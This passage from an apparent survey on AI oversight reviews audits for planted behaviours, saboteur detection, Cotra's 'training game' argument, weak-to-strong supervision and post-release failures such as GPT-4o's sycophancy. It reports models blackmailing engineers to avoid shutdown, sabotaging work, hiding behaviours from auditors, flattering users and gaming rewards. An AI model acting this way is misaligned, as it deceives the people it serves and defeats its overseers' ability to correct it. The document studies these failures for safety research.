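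In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in four versions of a model, making 56 in total. An auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. At least one guess was correct in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best of the additional tools, which used another model to write varied passages for the target to continue. On the hardest type of model, the average across tools was 22.2%.

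Some of these failures came from how the auditor searched. The researchers gave it conversations from Petri, a tool that tests models in scenarios developed from short written instructions. With these, the auditor identified a tendency to agree with users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found a model's concealed concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60, and its overall success rate fell slightly. Petri's default scenarios mostly involved opportunities for serious sabotage. Auditors that read summaries of the conversations questioned the model about a third as often, and many pursued ideas from Petri's scenarios, such as self-preservation.

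In other cases, the auditor had the evidence but misinterpreted it. One model became more excitable as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but auditors mistook it for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour. Some people supervising a coding agent similarly misread revealing output.

Sheshadri and colleagues also used adversarial training to make their models harder to audit. They searched for prompts that made a model admit its hidden behaviour, rewrote the answers to remove the admission, and trained the model on the results. Admissions became much rarer, but the behaviours remained. The researchers did this on purpose, but a developer could do it by accident if the judge flagged admissions of a problem and overlooked the problem itself. Anthropic has found that deceptive behaviour planted in a model can persist through safety training, including adversarial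 training.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the kind of audit Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations per model, and a human researcher, who had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, classified all five correctly.

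The automated auditor's overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor had flagged almost all the incriminating conversations individually, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The human researcher found this evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The harmless models in this test behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, and the saboteurs would have stood out against a better-behaved baseline. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and note that a model able to recognise a test might behave well during the audit and sabotage work after release.

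An auditor's own safety training can restrict the search too. *ANCHOR* (2026), which studies the deliberate misuse of AI agents, reports that existing auditors either refuse to play a malicious user or fail to obtain harmful results. When such an auditor finds few failures, the tested agent looks safer than it is.

AI agents can now fix alignment failures as well as find them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods and data for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, and the agents' best methods substantially reduced the targeted failures. Public benchmarks already measured these failures, so the agents had a score to improve. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that tests such as Petri are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, so an agent that optimises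 these scores has no direct incentive to fix a failure the tests do not detect.

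## Whether correction spreads to errors nobody caught

An overseer doesn't have to catch every error if correcting some also removes others. The earlier example of repeated training left out this possibility. A programmer whose colleagues point out a few off-by-one errors may start checking every index calculation and find an overflow those colleagues didn't know about. A model might learn an equally general lesson from its corrections.

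### Two lessons that fit the same corrections

Suppose an overseer flags 100 errors and training teaches the model to avoid all of them. The model may have learned "do not make errors" or "do not make errors the overseer notices". Both lessons produce the same outputs wherever the overseer judges correctly, so the developer can't tell from those cases which one the model learned. The outputs differ only where the overseer would miss an error, and the developer doesn't know that anything is wrong in those cases.

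Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, argues that human feedback pushes a sufficiently capable model towards the second lesson. She imagines a model, Alex, that a company trains on a wide variety of tasks using human feedback. Alex plans well and understands how its developers think and train it. Because people make systematic errors of judgement, deceit sometimes earns Alex more reward than honesty, and training reinforces the deceit. Cotra calls the result "playing the training game", in which Alex always appears safe but secretly manipulates people when that increases its reward.

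If the company caught Alex trying to seize control, the obvious response would be a large penalty. Cotra expects the penalty would make Alex more patient and calculating, so researchers would see fewer warning signs.

Cotra presents this as her best guess about what happens without specific efforts to prevent it. The scenario assumes that developers race to build the most powerful models they can and take only basic precautions. She thinks ordinary correction can deal with everyday problems, such as prejudiced speech or a model that deletes a codebase. People can usually recognise those errors.

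### Arguments for each lesson

"Do not make errors" is a simpler rule than "do not make errors the overseer will notice". Both require a model to identify what is right, but the second also requires it to predict what the overseer will notice. If training tends to find the simplest rule that fits the data, this favours the first rule. But a capable model has already learned a lot about what people overlook from human writing, so the extra prediction may add little complexity.

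The simpler lesson also fits the data less well if the data contains approved errors. In the earlier example, the overseer catches 90% of visible errors and 10% of hidden ones. An ideal learner that can recognise both kinds might start with odds of a million to one that the overseer catches 90% of all errors rather than mostly missing hidden ones. Suppose its data then includes ten hidden errors, of which the overseer approved nine and flagged one. Each approval is nine times likelier if the overseer mostly misses hidden errors, and the flag is nine times less likely. Together, the verdicts shift the odds by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million, which outweighs the initial preference.

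A neural network is not an ideal learner, and it may treat the approvals as noise. If developers train only on rewritten answers, the data contains no approvals to contradict the simpler lesson.

Rewards can favour the second lesson too. Suppose a model can solve 80% of its tasks. On the rest, it can admit failure and earn 0, or hand in a wrong answer, which the overseer catches 10% of the time. Admitting failure gives an average reward of 0.80, and handing in the wrong answers gives 0.98. A penalty of 9 for each caught error would remove this advantage, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. But in a blind spot the overseer never applies the penalty, so increasing it makes no difference.

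Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model tries. Cotra's Alex can work out which deceptions would earn reward, but a less capable model might never attempt them. Pretraining, which includes accounts of careful, honest work as well as stories about treacherous machines, partly determines what a model does instead.

The behaviour of existing models somewhat supports the first lesson. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he remains very worried about future ones. These models answer a huge variety of requests that no overseer reviewed in training, so good behaviour must carry over to many of those requests. This is weaker evidence about errors that people cannot recognise, because it is also people who judge that the models behave well.

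### Strong students and weak supervisors

Researchers can test how a supervisor's errors carry over by having a weak model supervise a stronger one on tasks with known answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) introduced this setup as an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves. Its experiments used models such as GPT-2 to supervise models such as GPT-4.

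*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then use it to label new examples. They fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for how well the student could have done. The performance gap recovered is

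PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matches the ceiling model. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 20/30, or 0.67.

This average can conceal a blind spot. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, and the supervisor is wrong on 100 questions about one subject. The student might copy those 100 mistakes and match the ceiling model on the other 900 questions. Its PGR would be 0 on the first group and 1 on the second, but still 0.67 overall.

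Burns and colleagues found that students consistently outperformed their supervisors, so a student need not inherit all of its supervisor's errors. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) discusses the hypothesis that labels only have to indicate which of a large model's existing abilities to use, not teach it new ones, and that they can do this even if some are wrong. Burns and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, which made it easier for those predictions to differ from the supervisor's labels. This improved results on most of their 22 language tasks.

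As with a verifier's errors, a student is more likely to pick up systematic mistakes than random ones. For example, a supervisor that always approves long answers can teach its student to approve them too. Longer training makes copying more likely. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's performance that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and on how well its confidence matches that accuracy. The paper also proves that, in one setting and under certain assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. A student that reproduces its supervisor's labels exactly has no such guarantee, which is one reason the paper warns against excessive training on weak labels.

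The size of the gap between supervisor and student also matters. *Co-Supervised Learning* reports an image-recognition test in which the student's ceiling was 0.74. The student recovered much of the performance gap when its supervisor was already close to that ceiling, but the share it recovered (PGR) fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker. If the same pattern holds when people supervise much more capable models, correction will carry over least when the capability gap is largest, which is when people most need it to.

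*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test in which a Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days searching for better methods and reached 0.97.

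One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong about each example, using clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student gives the same answer. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the method relies more on the student's answer. This is like correcting error counts with known detection rates, except that the method has to estimate the rates. It helps little on examples that both models get wrong.

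The agents could submit unlimited attempts and receive a PGR calculated from the correct labels. Real overseers lack this advantage because no correct labels exist for errors that nobody can recognise. The 0.78 method also failed to transfer to Anthropic's production training. With Claude Sonnet 4, the best configuration improved results by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that their way of extracting the model's own preferences was too crude, not that the approach is fundamentally limited.

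### Misbehaviour where the supervisor knows less

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, examined where a student's errors fall. They trained students on a weak supervisor's judgements about which of two replies was less harmful. In some runs, they added a conflicting goal, either by directly rewarding the student whenever it made a harmful choice or by adding training examples that favoured helpful replies.

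The conflicting goal made students fail on some cases that they would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues counted how many of these lost cases the strong model knew and the weak one did not. A model "knew" a case if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. Their deception score is

DS = lost cases that only the strong model knew / all lost cases.

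If the conflicting goal makes the student lose 50 cases, 15 of which only the strong model knew, the score is 0.3.

In the first set of experiments, with GPT-2 and OPT models, all scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 model was the supervisor. Scores were higher with stronger students or weaker supervisors. The same pattern appeared when students saw only which reply the supervisor preferred, without its confidence. The main conclusions also held in tests with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

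A student can get a positive score without exploiting its supervisor's ignorance. If 40% of cases are known only to the strong model, errors scattered at random would produce a score of about 0.4. A stronger student also knows more, which increases this percentage. Yang and colleagues checked for this with GPT-2-XL as the supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the percentage did. They concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive weaker ones.

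A simpler explanation is that a supervisor's labels are least reliable in cases outside its knowledge, so the student learns least from them there, and a conflicting goal can more easily change its answers. The student would not need to detect the gaps in the supervisor's knowledge or intend to deceive. Yang and colleagues similarly acknowledge that they could not separate deception from the effect of wrong labels in the runs without a conflicting goal. Under both explanations, a disproportionate share of the new errors can fall where the supervisor is unlikely to notice them.

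Training only on correct labels that the supervisor was confident in did not lower the scores. Having the weak model supervise an intermediate model, which then supervised the strong one, helped somewhat. The intermediate model could correctly judge some cases that the weak model could not, so there were fewer errors it was unable to catch.

### When training on advice changed actions

Experiments on Claude test more directly whether good behaviour carries over to situations missing from the training data. Anthropic had earlier found that, in fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behaviour in Claude 4 mainly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the scenarios Claude acted by itself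 and used tools.

The researchers think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the model had learned to behave well in conversations instead of learning either of the two lessons, and that habit did not fully extend to other settings.

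Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often they misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more explicit ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
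| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling the tests. In the advice data, a user faced the dilemma and Claude only discussed it, for example by helping to settle a copyright dispute about AI-generated content. In the tests, Claude itself had to decide what to do. The most important step in preparing the advice data was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

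Training on scenarios like the tests did not improve results on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the tests risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. More generally, training against a monitor can remove the signs of misbehaviour without removing the misbehaviour itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

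Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are good evidence that a general lesson can spread, because the advice and the stories did not demonstrate the behaviour the tests measured. But the researchers already knew about the blackmail and could compare many datasets by how much they reduced it, so it was not an uncaught error. The audit is closer to a test of unknown errors, though it can count only misbehaviour that its AI auditor provokes and recognises. A mistake in the constitution could also spread through the same training, much as unwanted habits have spread in released models.

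The results also do not remove the incentive that Cotra describes. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards if its training encouraged this, and they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover.

Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, about the work of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not the result of one experiment, but it dates from seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* and draws on experience with newer models. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training data had only a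 narrow effect.

Lindsey's team wants to monitor models' internal activations as well as their outputs and written reasoning, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Activations might also help distinguish the two lessons when they produce the same output, for example by showing that a model was considering what its overseer would notice. That would require a reliable way to interpret the activations.

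### Spread within ten known failures

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested how far fixes that their automated researchers had devised would spread. For each of ten alignment failures, these AI agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The team then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For prompt injection, for instance, the hidden benchmark involved an agent using tools, which was a different format from the benchmarks the agents had worked on.

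For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model's score on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced almost all the failures in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor.

Improvements from optimising a single benchmark, however, did not generalise. In the main experiments, the agents had to make progress on several benchmarks at once to score well. Each benchmark's score was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect performance that the method had closed, and the agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 4% of three gaps would score about 22%, although the ordinary average is 35%. Kutasov and colleagues also found that variety helped, as adding tool descriptions to chat-based safety training made models behave better in the blackmail and sabotage scenarios,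 even though the tools were of no use in the chats.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, it scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. A small dataset can therefore change many kinds of behaviour at once, at least when developers choose the data by measuring those behaviours.

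All the measured improvements were in the ten failures the researchers had set out to fix. The hidden benchmarks tested the same failures in a new form, such as privacy under a different set of rules. They do not show whether training a model to be less sycophantic also makes it less deceptive, or whether it reduces a failure nobody has identified. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, which excludes the hard-to-supervise research that concerns Bowkis and colleagues.

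Fixing one failure can also make others worse. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to respond more consistently can reinforce its bad tendencies. In their main experiments, instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, though no drop was large enough to rule out chance. An alignment failure outside the ten could have become rarer or more common without changing any reported alignment score.

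## Errors found only after release

Developers can train away a failure once somebody has identified it. Release exposes failures that nobody had identified, because users make a far wider range of requests than any test covers and often know things that an overseer doesn't. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but didn't make clear whether they meant cells in particular columns or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without checking first or making a backup. The user ran it and reported that all their data was gone. An overseer who saw only the request and the code might have approved the answer, since the code fit one of the request's two possible meanings.

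Training on users' reactions can improve a model. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor releases a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours, each trained on users' reactions to the previous one. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But users' reactions can also mislead a developer, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

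### The GPT-4o update

That month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

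OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model uses memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

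Before release, the offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts who tried it by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company launched the update despite the testers' unease because of the positive signals from users.

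The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

The new reward encouraged the flaw, and the review failed to stop it. Testers had seen the behaviour and some had sensed a problem, but OpenAI had no rule that allowed their judgement to block a release. Accounts differ on how clearly they recognised the problem. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to its over-the-top validation and that three employees described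 a chat channel set up to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the overseers had recognised the error and the company overruled them.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied on much the same evidence. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn good ratings, then judged it by ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used it. A model that won approval through flattery would do well on all of these. After release, users complained publicly and explained what was wrong, which can't be learned from an average rating. Complaints from a small minority of users can also expose a problem that barely changes the average.

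The rollback only partly corrected the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Company leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for psychological distress. In August, OpenAI introduced a less validating default model, GPT-5.

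The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases suggest that the problem was already affecting users less visibly before the April update made it obvious to OpenAI. They don't measure the harm done by the update, which was available for only a few days.

After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also says the company will give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback. That should help if people come to regret an answer they liked at first, but OpenAI has to wait to find out whether they do.

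### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a flaw that, unlike sycophancy, was almost impossible to see in any one answer. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

After that model's launch in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not find the cause until mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4.

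The decisive clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then took outputs from reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those for the same task that contained neither. The reward for following the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

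OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of creatures became more common in those outputs, they increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the Nerdy instructions. The company also reuses some of its models' outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A later model trained on such outputs could learn the habit of mentioning creatures without receiving the original reward.

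A reviewer would have had no good reason to reject most of these outputs. One "little goblin" in a metaphor is harmless, and may even be an improvement for a personality told to use language playfully. The flaw was how often the word appeared. If it appears in 1 in 10,000 answers from one model and 2.75 in 10,000 from a later one, a 175% increase, a reviewer who reads 1,000 answers from each will probably see no goblins in either set. In Casper and colleagues' proposed formula for feedback, the view v contained one answer at a time, so it left out the word's frequency. Counting words across millions of answers reveals the increase immediately, but someone first has to choose which words to count.

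Retraining also took time. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered them out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it had the habit too. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit.

The goblins were mostly a nuisance, but more serious errors can also be invisible to anyone who judges outputs one at a time. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that scored single replies from a customer-facing agent handling transactions. One kind of failure was adding unrequested items to a customer's shopping cart, which a judge can recognise only by comparing the reply with earlier turns. Human reviewers who read entire transcripts found all of the most serious errors of this kind. The judge did detect many other failures, but its scoring form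 had no category for them. In 113 of 114 cases where it detected a missing confirmation or a mistake in tracking the conversation, it recorded the problem under "brand voice". The rule for approving replies did not include that score, so, as with the GPT-4o testers' observations, the problems it recorded there had no effect on the decision.

### Searching conversations for unknown failures

Both of OpenAI's discoveries depended on people complaining or becoming curious. Sheahan describes a more systematic search that doesn't require anyone to specify which failures to expect. The company tested it on past ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed it to use their data. AI judges first look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. They then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could have caused this, and quote the evidence. AI models then group the results to find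 common patterns.

Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and admitted hours later that it couldn't. In another, it ended eight messages in a row by asking whether to take the obvious next step, until the user told it to stop. Sheahan reports that the judges also found some problems that the users did not seem to notice.

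Searching conversations where sentiment worsens is more efficient if violations are twice as common there, but it can still leave most violations unexamined. Suppose sentiment worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. The search then covers only about 18% of all violations, and 98% of the conversations it selects contain none. OpenAI has not published the actual rates. A search based on sentiment can also miss harm to people other than the user. The judges found a conversation in which ChatGPT wrote what may have been a romance scam, but only because the user's pleas for money looked like real distress. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch.

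On a test set drawn from real conversations and red-teaming, GPT-5 detected misalignment more accurately than OpenAI's older o3 model, which did better than o1. These AI judges also scored the severity of each problem from 0 to 7, and the stronger models' scores agreed more closely with those of human experts. The test therefore treats the experts' scores as the ground truth, so a judge that correctly gave a high score to a harm the experts had overlooked would appear badly calibrated. The results support using AI judges to apply expert judgement to millions of conversations, but provide little evidence of how well the judges find errors that experts can't recognise.

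In the strongest check, the search reproduced known differences between models without any information about them. For example, it found that GPT-5 had a less colloquial tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. Those differences were already public, so finding them is better evidence that the method can find real problems than that it can find all of them.

### Corrections that AI judges overlook

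When a user says an answer is wrong, a developer may want an AI judge to check the correction before training on it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such a judge often fails to recognise the better answer.

The researchers took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and programming. They had Gemini 3 Flash insert four kinds of error, such as reversing a condition in a piece of code, and write feedback explaining how to fix each one. Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each tried to improve the faulty answers with and without the feedback. Gemini fixed 86.3% of the errors without the feedback and 95.6% with it. The researchers also extracted 1,000 real complaints from public collections of conversations, excluding those that only expressed a personal preference. On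 these, feedback raised Gemini's success rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%.

The important cases are those in which Gemini fixed the problem only when it had the feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. It preferred the corrected one in 54.6% of the 205 cases with inserted errors and in 34% of the 215 cases with real complaints. In the remaining cases it either chose the uncorrected answer or called a tie. It did much better on revisions by Qwen, choosing the corrected one in 80.9% of the cases with inserted errors, probably because problems that are hard for a small model are often easy for a large one.

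The figure for real complaints is uncertain because another AI judge decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its agreement with human annotators was only 0.24 on real conversations (0 is chance). Agreement was 0.81 for inserted errors, so those results are more reliable. But the feedback in that experiment was always accurate, because its author had inserted the error, whereas real users are sometimes wrong.

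The findings still show a problem with using AI judges to filter corrections. A correction is most valuable when the model could not have found the error itself, but that is also when a similar model is least able to detect that the correction helped. A developer who kept only the corrections an AI judge endorsed could discard much of what users contributed. Even a vague complaint has some value. Gemini's success rate on inserted errors rose to 89.7% when it was told only that something was wrong.

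### Harms that users miss or reward

Users can correct only what they notice and report. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of these failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% of the failures were visible, and the other 9% were mixed. Some users accepted a confident wrong answer, while many others left.

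The 79% probably overstates how often users let a failure pass. In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no real opportunity to object. In conversations with several user messages, 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. Failures were much rarer, but most were still invisible. However, no user saw these answers, so the result is little evidence of how people react to current models. An AI also made the classifications, which were checked mainly by their agreement with another AI's.

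Users sometimes approve of harmful answers rather than merely failing to report them. In one of two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more balanced chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one ended up 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

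Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude had rated. Conversations that risked distorting people's beliefs, value judgements or actions all received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of what Claude told them. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and been harmed, for example by sending a message it had drafted. The researchers identified many of those cases by the regret users expressed, so the low ratings are unsurprising. The results suggest that users can rate harmful conversations highly until they recognise the harm.

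The comparison doesn't prove that people preferred the harmful answers, because they never rated an alternative, and people who leave ratings may differ from other users. Training on human preferences also doesn't necessarily amplify the problem. On 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers, a standard preference model at Anthropic neither encouraged nor discouraged them much.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot directly on users' approval. Users could attach a heart to a message, and did so for about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The version trained with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%. It became more cheerful, and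 it said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In some cases it kept saying goodbye to users who had not finished.

The reward model predicted changes in users' behaviour well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, but it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. A developer could therefore predict accurately what users will approve of and still know very little about whether the answers are true.

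### Delay and rare failures

Post-release feedback also arrives after the harm is done. On short coding tasks, Cursor usually receives a reaction within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours before a user sees the result. Judging finished work may give clearer feedback, but the agent will have had longer to act on a mistake. Faster retraining brings risks too. Cursor's model once learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The developers noticed it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

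Developers can get some of this evidence before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent conversations and having a new model write the next reply. The study used about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages might be estimated at 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater. In retrospect, the method would also have revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1, which used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

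A replay stops after the new model's reply, so it doesn't include the user's reaction. It could show that a model had written a macro to delete entire rows, but not that the user wanted to keep them. It also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and targeted tests for rare, severe risks.

Some errors would be unacceptable even once after release. A company can roll back a flattering chatbot within days, but it can't undo a successful attack on critical infrastructure or recover a stolen dangerous model. The same applies to the mistaken safety assessments that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Overseers have to find these errors before release, without the information that users supply about ordinary ones.

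## Estimating how many errors remain

Nobody can directly count the errors that every overseer missed, but the errors that overseers caught give some information about how many remain. When two reviewers work separately, the less their findings overlap, the more errors both have probably missed. Ecologists, statisticians and software engineers have developed formulas from this reasoning. Each formula assumes something about the unseen errors and fails when that assumption is wrong.

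### Two reviewers and their overlap

Capture-recapture began as a way to count animals. An ecologist marks some animals, releases them and later catches a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of the population. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to a study of fish in 1896 and an independent study of waterfowl in 1930, and point out that it suits any search by two or more people or agents.

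Suppose a text contains N errors, and two reviewers find each one with probabilities p and q. They find about a = pN and b = qN errors. If they work independently, they have about c = pqN in common. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, credits the mathematician George Pólya with the resulting estimate:

N ≈ ab / c.

If the reviewers find 40 and 30 errors, 24 of them in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together they have found 46, so about four remain. If there are another 50 errors that neither reviewer can recognise, the reviewers' counts don't change and the estimate stays at 50, but the true total is 100 and 54 errors remain.

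The estimate can also be badly wrong when the blind spot is only partial. The table shows the result when two overseers independently check the 1,000 outputs from the earlier example, each catching 90% of visible errors and 10% of hidden ones.

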